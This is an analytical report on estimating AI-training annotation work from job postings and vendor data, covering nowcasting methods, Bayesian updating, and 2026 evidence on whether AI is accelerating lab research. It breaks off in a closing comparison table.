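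Some accounts also represent more than one worker. In the same surveys, 21% of respondents had shared an account or passed work on to others. Kässi and colleagues write that this should increase their estimate by a factor of 1.21, which would give about 12.6 million people. Their final figure is 8.5 million, apparently because they divided by 1.21 instead of multiplying.

Mercor and Handshake each report about 30,000 contractors, but some people may work for both, so the combined total could be anywhere from about 30,000 to 60,000 people. Hours and pay can be added without double counting, because an hour worked for Mercor is not also an hour worked for Handshake.

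Registrations could rise because work is getting scarcer. *0 New AI Training Jobs Added* (aitrainer.work, 2026) advises annotators to join two or three platforms so that they always have tasks. If projects became less reliable and more people followed this advice, every platform could report more annotators while total hours worked fell.

### Permanent listings and unlike pay

Some vendors leave an advertisement up permanently to collect applicants. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs still showed generalist listings more than a year old from two vendors, AfterQuery and RemoExperts. Listings can also stay up after the jobs they describe are gone. One Mercor advertisement in aitrainer.work's newsletter carried a notice that it would soon be archived and that applicants should use a different one, but the newsletter still listed it 67 days after adding it.

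Such listings make a decline look smaller. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 listings are permanent, and real openings fall by half, from 4,000 to 2,000. The total falls by only 40%, from 5,000 to 3,000.

Counting only new listings, as the Online Labour Index does, mostly avoids this. AITraining.jobs had added 369 listings in the six days before its count of 4,968. If listings kept arriving at that rate and the total stayed the same, the average listing would remain up for about 12 weeks. The total would take weeks to reflect a sudden stop in hiring, while the number of new listings would drop at once. However, a vendor that hires steadily through one permanent advertisement would add nothing to the count of new listings, so an analyst should track permanent listings separately and note when a vendor removes one.

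Pay figures are hard to combine because platforms state them in different units. In AITraining.jobs' listings, Braintrust offered $11 an hour for Vietnamese voice work, while Babel Audio offered Arabic transcribers up to $110 per hour of audio. If an hour of audio takes five hours to transcribe, the transcriber earns at most $22 per hour of work. ZipRecruiter gives the average pay for part-time AI annotation as $58,415 a year. That is about $28 an hour for someone who works full time and $56 for someone who works 20 hours a week.

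An analyst can convert advertised pay to US dollars per hour worked if the advertisement gives enough information, and should leave that pay figure out otherwise. "Up to" rates belong in a separate series, because a vendor can raise the maximum without paying most people more.

### Weights for vendors of different sizes

Even with clean data, the result depends on how an analyst combines the vendors. Suppose vendor A's openings fall while vendor B's rise:

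| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings before | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Openings after | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Change | −60% | +120% | 0% |

The total is flat, but the average of the two percentage changes is (−60% + 120%) ÷ 2 = +30%. The average is misleading because it gives both vendors the same weight, although A started with twice as many openings. Weighting each change by the vendor's starting share gives the right answer:

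(2/3 × −60%) + (1/3 × 120%) = 0%

The error gets worse if an analyst averages percentage changes every month and multiplies the results. Suppose both vendors return to their original numbers the next month. A rises by 150% and B falls by 55%, an average of +48%. An index that started at 100 would go to 130 and then to 192, when it should have returned to 100.

Fixed weights prevent this. The analyst chooses a base month, weights each vendor by its size in that month, and compares every later month with the base month. When the vendors' numbers return to their base-month levels, the index returns to 100.

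The weights can be based on hours of work instead of shares of openings. If a typical opening leads to 100 hours of work at A and 50 at B, total hours in the example fall by 24%, from 125,000 to 95,000, even though the number of openings is flat. Vendors' totals for contractors' pay, where they exist, could provide rough weights of this kind.

### Chaining when platforms come and go

Fixed weights go out of date quickly in this market. Handshake's AI training business was tiny in early 2025, so weights set then would give it almost no influence on the index in 2026. An analyst has to update the weights occasionally and add new platforms without creating a jump in the index.

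Chaining does this by calculating growth only from platforms that appear in both of the periods being compared. For a simple count of openings:

new index = old index × (openings now ÷ openings before, on platforms tracked in both periods)

Suppose an analyst starts tracking vendor C in February, although C has been hiring for years:

| Month | A and B | C | Index from raw total | Chained index |
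|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,500 | Not tracked | 100 | 100 |
| February | 1,500 | 600 | 140 | 100 |
| March | 1,575 | 630 | 147 | 105 |

The raw total jumps by 40% in February only because the analyst has found another source. The chained index excludes C until March, when there are two months of its data to compare.

According to *Online Labour Index 2020* (Stephany, Kässi and colleagues, 2021), the Online Labour Index used this method in September 2020, when it added three Spanish-language and three Russian-language platforms. An annotation index would need good records of such changes. Stephany and colleagues list Fiverr among the original five platforms, but Kässi and Lehdonvirta's paper lists Guru instead.

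Chaining fails when work moves to a vendor that the index doesn't yet track. Suppose A loses 600 openings because its customers switch to C, a new company. The total for A and B falls from 1,500 openings to 900, and the index drops to 60. When the analyst later adds C and its 600 openings, chaining keeps the index at 60, although the market is as big as before. An index that tracked Scale AI but not its rivals in June 2025 could have shown a false decline of this kind. An analyst should count a newly founded vendor as having had zero openings before it started, and use chaining only to add older vendors that the index had missed. When a vendor closes, its openings should fall to zero instead of dropping out of the comparison.

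### Separate series by skill

Even a correct total can hide the most important change, a shift from generalists to experts. If A hires only generalists and B hires only experts, the flat total combines a 60% fall for generalists with a 120% rise for experts. Automated grading should produce this pattern, which would be visible only in separate series for generalists and experts.

Job titles alone won't separate the groups. Cohere uses "Data Annotation Specialist" both for people with data science skills, whom it pays 40 Canadian dollars an hour, and for generalists, whom it pays 30. An analyst would have to read the duties and required skills, as CSET did, and apply the same rules every year. If the rules changed each year, as Lightcast's list of AI skills does, a job could move from one series to another even if the work stayed the same.

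Country also matters, especially for pay. Across all countries, Surge's median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance is 25 times Welo Data's, partly because the two platforms hire in different countries. Among jobs open to US residents, the widest gap is half as large.

But dividing the openings into more groups leaves fewer in each. AITraining.jobs sorts its listings into 12 kinds of work. Spread evenly across 60 platforms, its 4,968 openings would come to about seven for each kind of work on each platform, and a single recruitment drive could double that number. An analyst estimating a trend would do better to pool the platforms and keep only a few groups, such as programmers, other experts and generalists. Programmers need their own series, even a small one, because coding is where automated annotation is most closely connected to automated research.

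## How does nowcasting from job postings work, and would it work here?

Nowcasting means estimating the current value of a quantity from fast, imperfect data before official figures exist. Central banks use it to estimate economic growth, because governments publish a quarter's figure only after the quarter has ended. Job postings can help estimate labor market figures, such as the number of open jobs or the unemployment rate.

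The official count of open jobs in the US comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A job counts as open if work is available on the last business day of the month, someone could start within 30 days, and the employer is recruiting from outside. The results take weeks to appear, and the share of employers who respond fell from 58% in summer 2019 to 32% in summer 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's The FRED Blog (2023).

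Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, publishes faster data. Its daily index of job postings is updated weekly, with February 1, 2020 set to 100. If postings and official openings have moved together in the past, an analyst can use the latest postings to estimate openings that BLS has not yet reported.

### Bridge regressions

The simplest way to do this is a bridge regression. The analyst takes the months for which both figures exist and fits a straight line through them:

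official figure = a + b × fast figure + error

The analyst chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors, then puts the newest fast figure into the equation.

A worked case is the Economic Policy Institute's *Historically, Indeed job posting closely relate to total job openings*, which compares monthly figures from October 2020 onward. The fitted line is:

openings in thousands = 64.977 × Indeed's index of new postings − 250.96

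In September 2025 the index was about 108.3, so the line gave an estimate of 6.78 million openings. The official count, reported in the institute's *Job postings from Indeed track job openings from BLS JOLTS*, was 7.66 million, so the nowcast was about 11% too low.

This was a large miss for a line that had fit the past well. It accounted for 91% of the variation in openings, and its average error through August 2025 was about 400,000 openings, or 4%. But the errors came in long runs. The line overestimated openings in all 15 months from May 2023 to July 2024 and underestimated them in all 11 months from October 2024 to August 2025. Between July 2024 and May 2025, an analyst who had only the postings would have seen openings fall steadily, by 13% in total, while the official count rose by 3%.

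### State-space models and the Kalman filter

A bridge regression treats the official figure as the truth. A state-space model instead assumes that nobody observes the true value, and that every series measures it with some error. It has two kinds of equation:

true value this month = c + ρ × true value last month + shock

reading from source i = aᵢ + bᵢ × true value this month + measurement error

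The first equation describes how the true value changes over time. If ρ is close to 1, most of last month's level carries over. Each source has its own version of the second equation, which describes how that source relates to the true value.

The Kalman filter is a procedure for estimating the true value from these equations. Each month it makes a prediction from the previous estimate, then moves the prediction toward the new reading. How far it moves depends on the variance of each, which is the average squared error:

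weight on the reading = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of reading)

Suppose an index of annotation work has a predicted value of 100 with a variance of 25, and a new reading from job postings is 80 with a variance of 75. The weight is 25 ÷ (25 + 75) = 0.25, so the new estimate is:

100 + 0.25 × (80 − 100) = 95

The reading also makes the estimate more certain, reducing its variance from 25 to (1 − 0.25) × 25 = 18.75. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range around the new estimate runs from about 87 to 103. That range includes 100, so the analyst can't rule out that the true value stayed there, even though postings fell by a fifth.

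Giving each new reading so little weight makes the filter slow to reflect a real change. Suppose the true value has dropped permanently to 80 and every later reading is 80. If ordinary monthly changes add 6.25 to the variance before each update, the weight stays at 0.25. The estimates are then 95, 91, 88, 86 and 85, so after five months the estimate is still about 5 points too high.

### Finding a common movement in many series

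With dozens of series, an analyst can use a dynamic factor model, which divides each series into a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own. The standard example is by Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, who estimated US economic growth from about 200 monthly series. In simplified form, with one common factor, their model is:

series i = averageᵢ + loadingᵢ × common factor + own movementᵢ

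growth this quarter = α + β × common factor

A series' loading measures how strongly it responds to the common factor. Suppose three vendors' postings have loadings of 1, 1 and 0.5. If the factor falls by 10, postings should fall by 10 at the first two vendors and by 5 at the third. If the third vendor's postings rise by 30 instead, the model attributes most of the difference to something specific to that vendor, such as a recruiting campaign.

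Statistical agencies release their figures on different days, so in any given week some series run to the current month and others stop a month or two earlier. Giannone and colleagues call this the "jagged edge" of the data. They first estimate the loadings using only the months for which every series is complete. Then they run a version of the Kalman filter on all the data and give each missing figure an infinite variance, so that it has zero weight.

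Giannone and colleagues tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004. In the first month of a quarter, it was less accurate than assuming constant growth. It did better than that assumption only in the second month, when the first employment report for that quarter came out. Early business surveys improved the estimate a lot, but industrial production added almost nothing because earlier releases had already supplied the same information. Even with 200 series and more than 20 years of data, the model predicted later quarters no better than assuming constant growth did.

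### How accurate have postings been?

Job postings usually follow official vacancies closely in large economies. The Economic Policy Institute puts the correlation between Indeed's postings and JOLTS at 0.95 from February 2020 to August 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) compared the mix of occupations in its postings with the mix among newly hired workers, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 in the UK, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain.

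Advertised pay was less reliable for the highest earners. In four countries, the best-paid tenth of new workers earned more than Indeed's postings suggested. Employers may leave pay out of advertisements for highly paid jobs, or state a minimum and expect to negotiate. Vendors that recruit physicians and lawyers might do the same, and an index would then underestimate experts' pay.

Reweighting can correct postings that cover some industries better than others. Turrell, Speigner and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming Naturally Occurring Text Data into Economic Statistics*, used 15 million advertisements that the British job site Reed published between 2008 and 2016. Reed had about 40% as many vacancies as the official survey overall. It came close to the official count in professional and scientific work but fell far short in manufacturing and public administration. The researchers gave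 each advertisement a weight:

weight = official vacancies in the industry that month ÷ Reed vacancies in the industry that month

If the official survey found 10,000 vacancies in an industry and Reed had 2,000, each Reed advertisement counted as five. The correlation with the official total rose from 0.93 to 0.98.

That improvement is not a test of nowcasting, because the weights already contain the official figures. Multiplying Reed's count in each industry by these weights and adding the results must give the official total, except for rounding and seasonal adjustment. Turrell and colleagues wanted the postings for a breakdown by occupation and region, which the official survey doesn't provide. Their method could divide a known total of annotation hours among lawyers, doctors and programmers, but it can't produce the total.

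The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has tested postings as part of a real nowcast. Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, estimate the US unemployment rate just before BLS publishes it. They combine 13 series, including postings from Indeed and Lightcast, Google searches about unemployment, claims for unemployment benefits and Bloomberg's consensus of economists' forecasts. They then checked how the model would have done from January 2018 to March 2026, and what happened when they removed some of the series:

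| Forecast of the unemployment rate | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.14 |
| Model without the consensus forecast | 0.18 |
| Consensus forecast alone | 0.23 |
| Model without the consensus forecast, benefit claims or JOLTS | 0.27 |
| No change from last month | 0.30 |

Without the consensus forecast and those official series, the model was only 11% more accurate than assuming nothing had changed. Most of the full model's advantage came from the pandemic, when unemployment changed very fast. In ordinary times, it was about as accurate as the consensus forecast. There are no benefit claims data or consensus forecasts for annotation work, so the fourth row is the best guide to how accurate an annotation nowcast could be, and even that model was trained on official unemployment data.

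Payroll records have done better than postings. In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) built a state-space model from two measures of private employment, the official monthly survey and an index they made from ADP's payroll records, which cover about a fifth of private US employees. The best simple combination weighted ADP at 0.49 and the survey at 0.51. The combined estimate of a month's change in employment had a standard error (the typical size of error) of 34,000 jobs, against 65,000 for the survey alone.

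The ADP index was especially useful in the 2008 recession. By August 2008, private employers had cut about 1.4 million jobs, but the official figures available at the time showed a loss of 750,000, while the ADP index showed a loss of about 1 million. But the index overestimated employment growth in every year from 2013 to 2017, once by more than a million jobs. Cajner and colleagues could see and correct this because BLS publishes a near-complete count of jobs from unemployment insurance records, about two quarters late.

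### Why Google Flu Trends failed

Google Flu Trends is the best-known nowcast that went wrong. It used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness, before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 analysis in *Science*, found that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between late August 2011 and the start of September 2013.

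One cause was the way Google chose the search terms. Its engineers searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they follow the same seasons. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in winter, when flu is common. The first version still partly detected winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

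Google also changed its search engine in ways that could lead people to search for flu treatments more often even if no more of them were ill. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. One season of alarming news coverage, which some commentators blamed instead, can't explain errors that lasted two years.

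These errors were easy to correct because one week's error helped predict the next. A simple projection from old CDC data had an average error of 0.311, while Google Flu Trends had 0.486. Combining the two and adjusting for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.232. The searches did contain useful information, but extracting it required the CDC's figures.

An index of annotation jobs could fail in the same ways. An analyst who tried hundreds of combinations of job titles and platforms would probably find one that fell just when a new model came out. A vendor could redesign its job board and double its listings overnight. Vendors might even inflate their listings if they knew that investors followed the index. Google's errors came to light because its estimates could be checked against the CDC's reports, but no agency publishes a count of annotators' hours to check this index against.

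### What annotation lacks

Without an official series, an analyst can't estimate a bridge regression, because that series is what the regression predicts. The analyst can still run a state-space model, but its results are harder to interpret. Cajner and colleagues fixed the scale of their estimate by assuming that it moved one for one with the official survey. A model built only from vendors' postings would estimate whatever those postings have in common, which might be hours of work or just how eagerly vendors collect applicants.

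When the US government shutdown interrupted official jobs figures in the fall of 2025, private estimates disagreed about whether employment was rising or falling. For September, ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs, while Revelio Labs, which uses online profiles, estimated a gain of 60,000, even though both companies had years of official figures to calibrate against. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) says that private estimates "lose their anchor" without official data. Lightcast also uses an official survey, JOLTS, to check its postings for anomalies.

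The history is also too short. An index that began in January 2025 would have 24 monthly readings by the end of 2026, with only two Decembers. If postings fell in both, an analyst couldn't tell whether vendors always hire less in December or two labs happened to finish projects then. By comparison, Indeed estimates its seasonal adjustments from three years of data, and Giannone and colleagues' data began in 1982.

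Adding more platforms won't solve the problem of having few buyers. Factor models work because movements specific to one series tend to cancel out across many series. If 1,000 equally large buyers each change their orders at random by about 10% a month, the total typically changes by only 0.3%. With five such buyers, it changes by 4.5%. About five companies account for most spending on annotation, and if one with a fifth of the market pauses its orders, total hours fall by 20%. Every vendor that serves that company may lose postings at once, so the company's decision would appear in the model as a movement of the whole market.

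The ratio of job postings to actual openings also changes over time, even in the ordinary labor market. US postings on Indeed rose by 112% between January 2015 and January 2020, while official openings rose by only 35%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Employers were moving their recruiting online, where advertising is cheaper. An analyst who used the 2015 ratio to estimate openings in 2020 would have overestimated them by 57%.

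A job opening now indicates less hiring than it did a decade ago. US employers made about 1.17 hires a month for every open job in early 2014 and 0.80 in early 2025. Vacancy data also miss many hires. More than 40% of hires happen at workplaces that reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month, according to research by Steven Davis and colleagues cited by Workshift, a news site about education and work.

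These relationships could change much faster in annotation, because automation can change how many hours of work each posting leads to. Suppose a typical posting in 2025 leads to 100 hours of grading, and a typical posting in 2027 leads to 30 hours of correcting rubrics that a model drafted. If the number of postings stays the same, hours fall by 70% but the index doesn't change.

### A workable design

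Nobody appears to have published a nowcast of annotation work. The design below is therefore untested, and its numbers are illustrations.

An analyst could begin with separate series of new postings for generalists, programmers and other experts, after removing duplicates and weighting the vendors.

A state-space model would then estimate hours for each group:

log of hours this month = log of hours last month + shock

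log of reading from source i = aᵢ + log of hours this month + error

Logarithms express changes in proportional terms, so aᵢ absorbs the permanent difference in size between sources. Besides postings, the sources could include surveys of annotators' hours, as well as estimates of hours made by dividing vendors' published totals for contractors' pay by estimated average hourly pay. Most months would have no figure for total pay, and in those months the Kalman filter would give that source no weight.

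The sources should have different causes of error. ADP's records improved on the official survey partly because the two samples were largely independent. If two sources each have an error variance of 100 and their errors are independent, their average has a variance of 50. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 90, so the second source adds little. Two job boards that list the same vendors' openings would have a correlation close to that, so combining a job board with a survey of annotators would reduce the error more.

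The analyst also needs a way to notice sudden breaks, because the Kalman filter adjusts to them slowly. Change-point detection looks for the moment when a series starts to behave differently. One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers use to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. Each month the analyst calculates how far the reading fell short of what the earlier trend predicted, subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise, and adds the result to a running total:

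new total = old total + shortfall − allowance (or zero, if this is negative)

When the total passes a chosen threshold, the analyst concludes that something has probably changed. Suppose the generalist index should be 100 every month, the allowance is 5 and the threshold is 20:

| Month | Reading | Shortfall | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 88 | 12 | 7 |
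| 4 | 86 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 21 |
| 6 | 84 | 16 | 32 |

The alarm comes in month 5. The total was last at zero in month 2, so the break probably began in month 3. The three low readings in a row were convincing only together. The analyst can then raise the variance of the Kalman filter's prediction so that the estimate catches up faster. Raising it from 25 to 225 increases the weight on a new reading from 0.25 to 0.75. If the estimate is 95 and the next reading is 80, the estimate drops to about 84 instead of 91.

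A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. If the index's errors are independent from month to month and typically about 8 points, the settings in the table would produce a false alarm about once in ten years. An analyst who applied them to 12 separate kinds of work should expect more than one false alarm a year. The rate would be higher if the errors came in long runs, as they did in the Economic Policy Institute's comparison of postings with JOLTS.

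An alarm shows when postings changed but not why, so the analyst would still have to compare vendors and kinds of work to rule out a lost customer or a breach. Even if generalist postings changed abruptly at five vendors in the same quarter and expert postings did not, the cause could be one large lab's change of plan rather than automated grading.

### Publishing revisions

Every estimate in such an index would need revising. An analyst might discover a vendor months after it began hiring, or learn that an advertisement that looked new was one the vendor always keeps posted. Established series are revised too. The job site Indeed changed its method in January 2021 and recalculated its whole history, and the St. Louis Fed warns in its FRED database that the new numbers may differ significantly from the original ones.

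The analyst should therefore keep every version and publish the old estimates beside the new ones. Otherwise readers can't tell how well the index performed at the time, because later data make past estimates look better. Brave and colleagues checked for this by repeating their test with the figures that BLS and other agencies first published. The average error rose from 0.14 to 0.15 percentage points.

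Past revisions also show roughly how much to trust the newest figure. If first estimates usually change by six points within three months, a five-point drop in the latest month means little. But revisions reveal only the errors that later data correct. If postings gradually stop representing hours of work, the index could be wrong even when revisions are small.

It would also help to publish, before any results, which job titles count as annotation, how the weights work and what triggers an alarm. An analyst bound by these rules couldn't search for the combination of platforms that best fit a story about automation. Google's engineers did a similar search for the queries that best fit flu data, and it turned up queries about basketball.

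### What could replace the missing benchmark

The best replacement would be a yearly total of paid hours from the vendors' own records, split between generalists, programmers and other experts. It would be useful even if it arrived late. BLS corrects its monthly employment survey only once a year, using the near-complete count from insurance records, and spreads the correction evenly over the preceding months.

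An analyst could correct an annotation index in the same way. Suppose the index rises from 100 to 130 over a year, but the vendors' records show that hours rose to 154. The index ended the year 24 points too low, so the analyst would add 2 points to the first month, 4 to the second, and so on up to 24 in the twelfth. This corrects the year's growth but not its timing. Even if the error all came from one month, the correction would spread it over twelve, so the analyst would need postings or surveys to date the change.

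Vendors have little reason to publish these records, since customers and rivals could learn from them. They might share the records with a statistical agency or a university that published only totals, but even totals can reveal too much when few companies take part. If only Mercor and Handshake took part, each could subtract its own hours from the total and learn the other's.

Payment companies could also supply data. ADP gave Federal Reserve researchers access to its payroll records with the names of the businesses removed. Stripe, which some vendors use to pay contractors, or the payroll company Deel could in principle do the same for annotation. Their records would show payments rather than intentions to hire. They would also cover many vendors, although a vendor that switched to a different payment company would seem to have stopped hiring.

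A regular survey of annotators would be easier to start because it doesn't require any company's permission. If researchers asked 400 annotators every month how many hours they worked, and the answers averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 12, the standard error would be 12 ÷ √400 = 0.6 hours, or 3% of the average. The researchers would have to keep asking people who had stopped getting work and count their hours as zero, or the survey would miss a decline in work. They would also have to add new annotators as they joined the industry.

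Until something like this exists, an analyst can test the index against the few figures that vendors publish. Mercor's daily payments to contractors rose to about two and a half times their October 2025 level within a year. If an index of Mercor's postings had stayed flat over those months, it would have failed as a measure of hours. The analyst should also compare the index with a simple forecast, such as one that assumes payments will keep growing at their previous rate. Google Flu Trends did worse than a simple projection from old data, and Google might have noticed years earlier if it had made that comparison every week.

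## How much should a change in the market move a forecast?

Suppose an annotation index sounds an alarm, and the analyst has ruled out a lost customer, a breach and the other obvious confounders. A forecaster still has to decide how much more likely the alarm makes it that AI is doing a lab's research. Bayes' rule answers this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Nobody has measured these ratios for annotation jobs, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrations.

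### Bayes' rule in numbers

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that AI does most of the research at one or more leading labs puts the odds at 1 to 9. The forecaster then sees postings for generalists fall by a third in six months. If the chance of such a fall is 40% when the hypothesis is true and 20% when it is false, since labs also cancel orders for other reasons, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. The odds become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%.

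Several changes together can move a forecast more. Suppose programmers lose training work at vendors that serve several different labs, and no rival vendor or in-house team picks the work up, while the labs spend more on training. A forecaster might give this combination a 12% chance if AI does most of the research and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and the probability rises to 40%.

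A forecast should also move when a sign doesn't appear. If generalist postings don't fall, the ratio is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, and the probability drops from 10% to about 8%. If the joint pattern doesn't appear, the ratio is 88 ÷ 98, or 0.90, and the probability only drops to 9%. The joint pattern is rarer, so it moves the forecast more when it appears but less when it doesn't.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point:

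| Probability before | No fall in generalist postings (ratio 0.75) | Fall in generalist postings (ratio 2) | Joint pattern (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 18% | 40% |
| 30% | 24% | 46% | 72% |
| 50% | 43% | 67% | 86% |

Large ratios are hard to justify, because annotators' jobs are connected to research mainly through the training pipeline. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a lab's pipeline needs almost no people if AI does most of its research, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Even someone who could inspect the pipeline would then get a ratio of only 70 ÷ 30 = 2.3. Job postings are a blurrier view of the same thing. If a sharp fall in postings has a 60% chance with such a pipeline and a 10% chance without one, the probability of a fall is:

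if AI does most of the research: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

if it doesn't: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

A ratio of 6 about the pipeline has shrunk to 1.8 about research, which would raise the forecast from 10% to 17%.

The connection is probably closer in coding. But even if those chances were 90% and 10% for a coding pipeline, the pattern would have to be about 18 times as likely with an automated coding pipeline as without one to give a likelihood ratio of 6 for automated research. So 6 is a generous figure for the joint pattern, and an analyst who claims a much higher ratio from job data has probably overlooked a confounder.

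### Layoffs with the same cause

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Suppose one lab cancels an order it had split between two vendors, and both vendors lay people off. An analyst who gives each layoff a ratio of 2 and multiplies the ratios gets 4, which raises the 10% to 31%. If the lab had split the order among five vendors and all five laid people off, the same method would give a ratio of 32 and a probability of 78%, even though the layoffs all came from one decision.

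The correct ratio for the second layoff uses its probability given that the first has happened. If both vendors lost the same order, the second layoff was very likely whatever the reason for the cancellation. Its chance might be 90% if AI does most of the research and 80% if it doesn't. The ratio for both layoffs together is then 2 × (90 ÷ 80) = 2.25, and the probability rises to 20%, barely more than after the first.

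News reports can overlap in the same way. For example, 茄子's article about Mercor's finances relays The Information's reporting on a single financial document, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

Related observations can also be stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest. Rising compute spending is weak evidence by itself, since labs spend more almost every year. But suppose half of the 20% chance that generalist postings fall without automated research comes from funding shocks, which also lead labs to cut compute spending. If postings fall while compute spending rises, the forecaster can rule out those cases. That lowers the 20% to about 10% and raises the ratio from 2 to about 4.

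### Searching until something falls

An analyst who watches enough series will always find one that has dropped. If each series has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that postings collapse in at least one place even if AI isn't doing the research is 46% across 12 kinds of work and 95% across 60 platforms. A collapse on at least one of the 60 platforms is therefore almost certain whether or not AI does the research, so its likelihood ratio can't be higher than about 1.05. The same collapse on a platform chosen in advance might have been strong evidence.

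One remedy is to make each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by 60. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but an analyst would miss most real changes in small series. A better remedy is to name one or two series beforehand, such as programmers' hours, and treat a surprise in any other series as a hypothesis to check on later data.

It also helps to report the series that didn't move. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities on four measures and found it on three, around the time that reasoning models arrived. A single straight line best fit the fourth, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, so a report using only that measure would have found no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

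A market total can mislead because its growth depends on the mix of companies in it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An annotation index could also accelerate as a fast-growing vendor becomes a larger part of it, even if no vendor is growing faster than before.

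### Testing the idea on 2026

Several labs released evidence about the pace of their research in 2026, which makes a retrospective test possible. None of it shows AI doing nearly all of a lab's research, so we can test only whether annotation data would have revealed that AI was speeding research up.

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an analysis of the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156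 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

AI may not have caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used. That explanation fits the sudden break in February at least as well as automation does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord fears, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. Two broader capability indexes don't show the break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the measures differ because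 some models gain more than others from producing longer outputs.

The evidence from Anthropic is more direct. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that growth in computing power didn't explain this, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks.

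A doubling implies that AI speeds up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because each new idea is harder to find than the last, she estimates a speedup of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times. But Anthropic rated only 26% of its research at level 4 in August. If AI did that part instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, so a tenfold gain would also require very large time savings on the work that people still lead.

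Others read Anthropic's curve differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with other choices of models and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

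Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build its successors. The two statements can both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu's remark is the weaker evidence because it came without a measurement.

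Set beside this record, the annotation market looks like this:

| Period | Annotation market | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | xAI dismisses generalists, and Mercor cuts their pay | Anthropic's models begin to improve faster |
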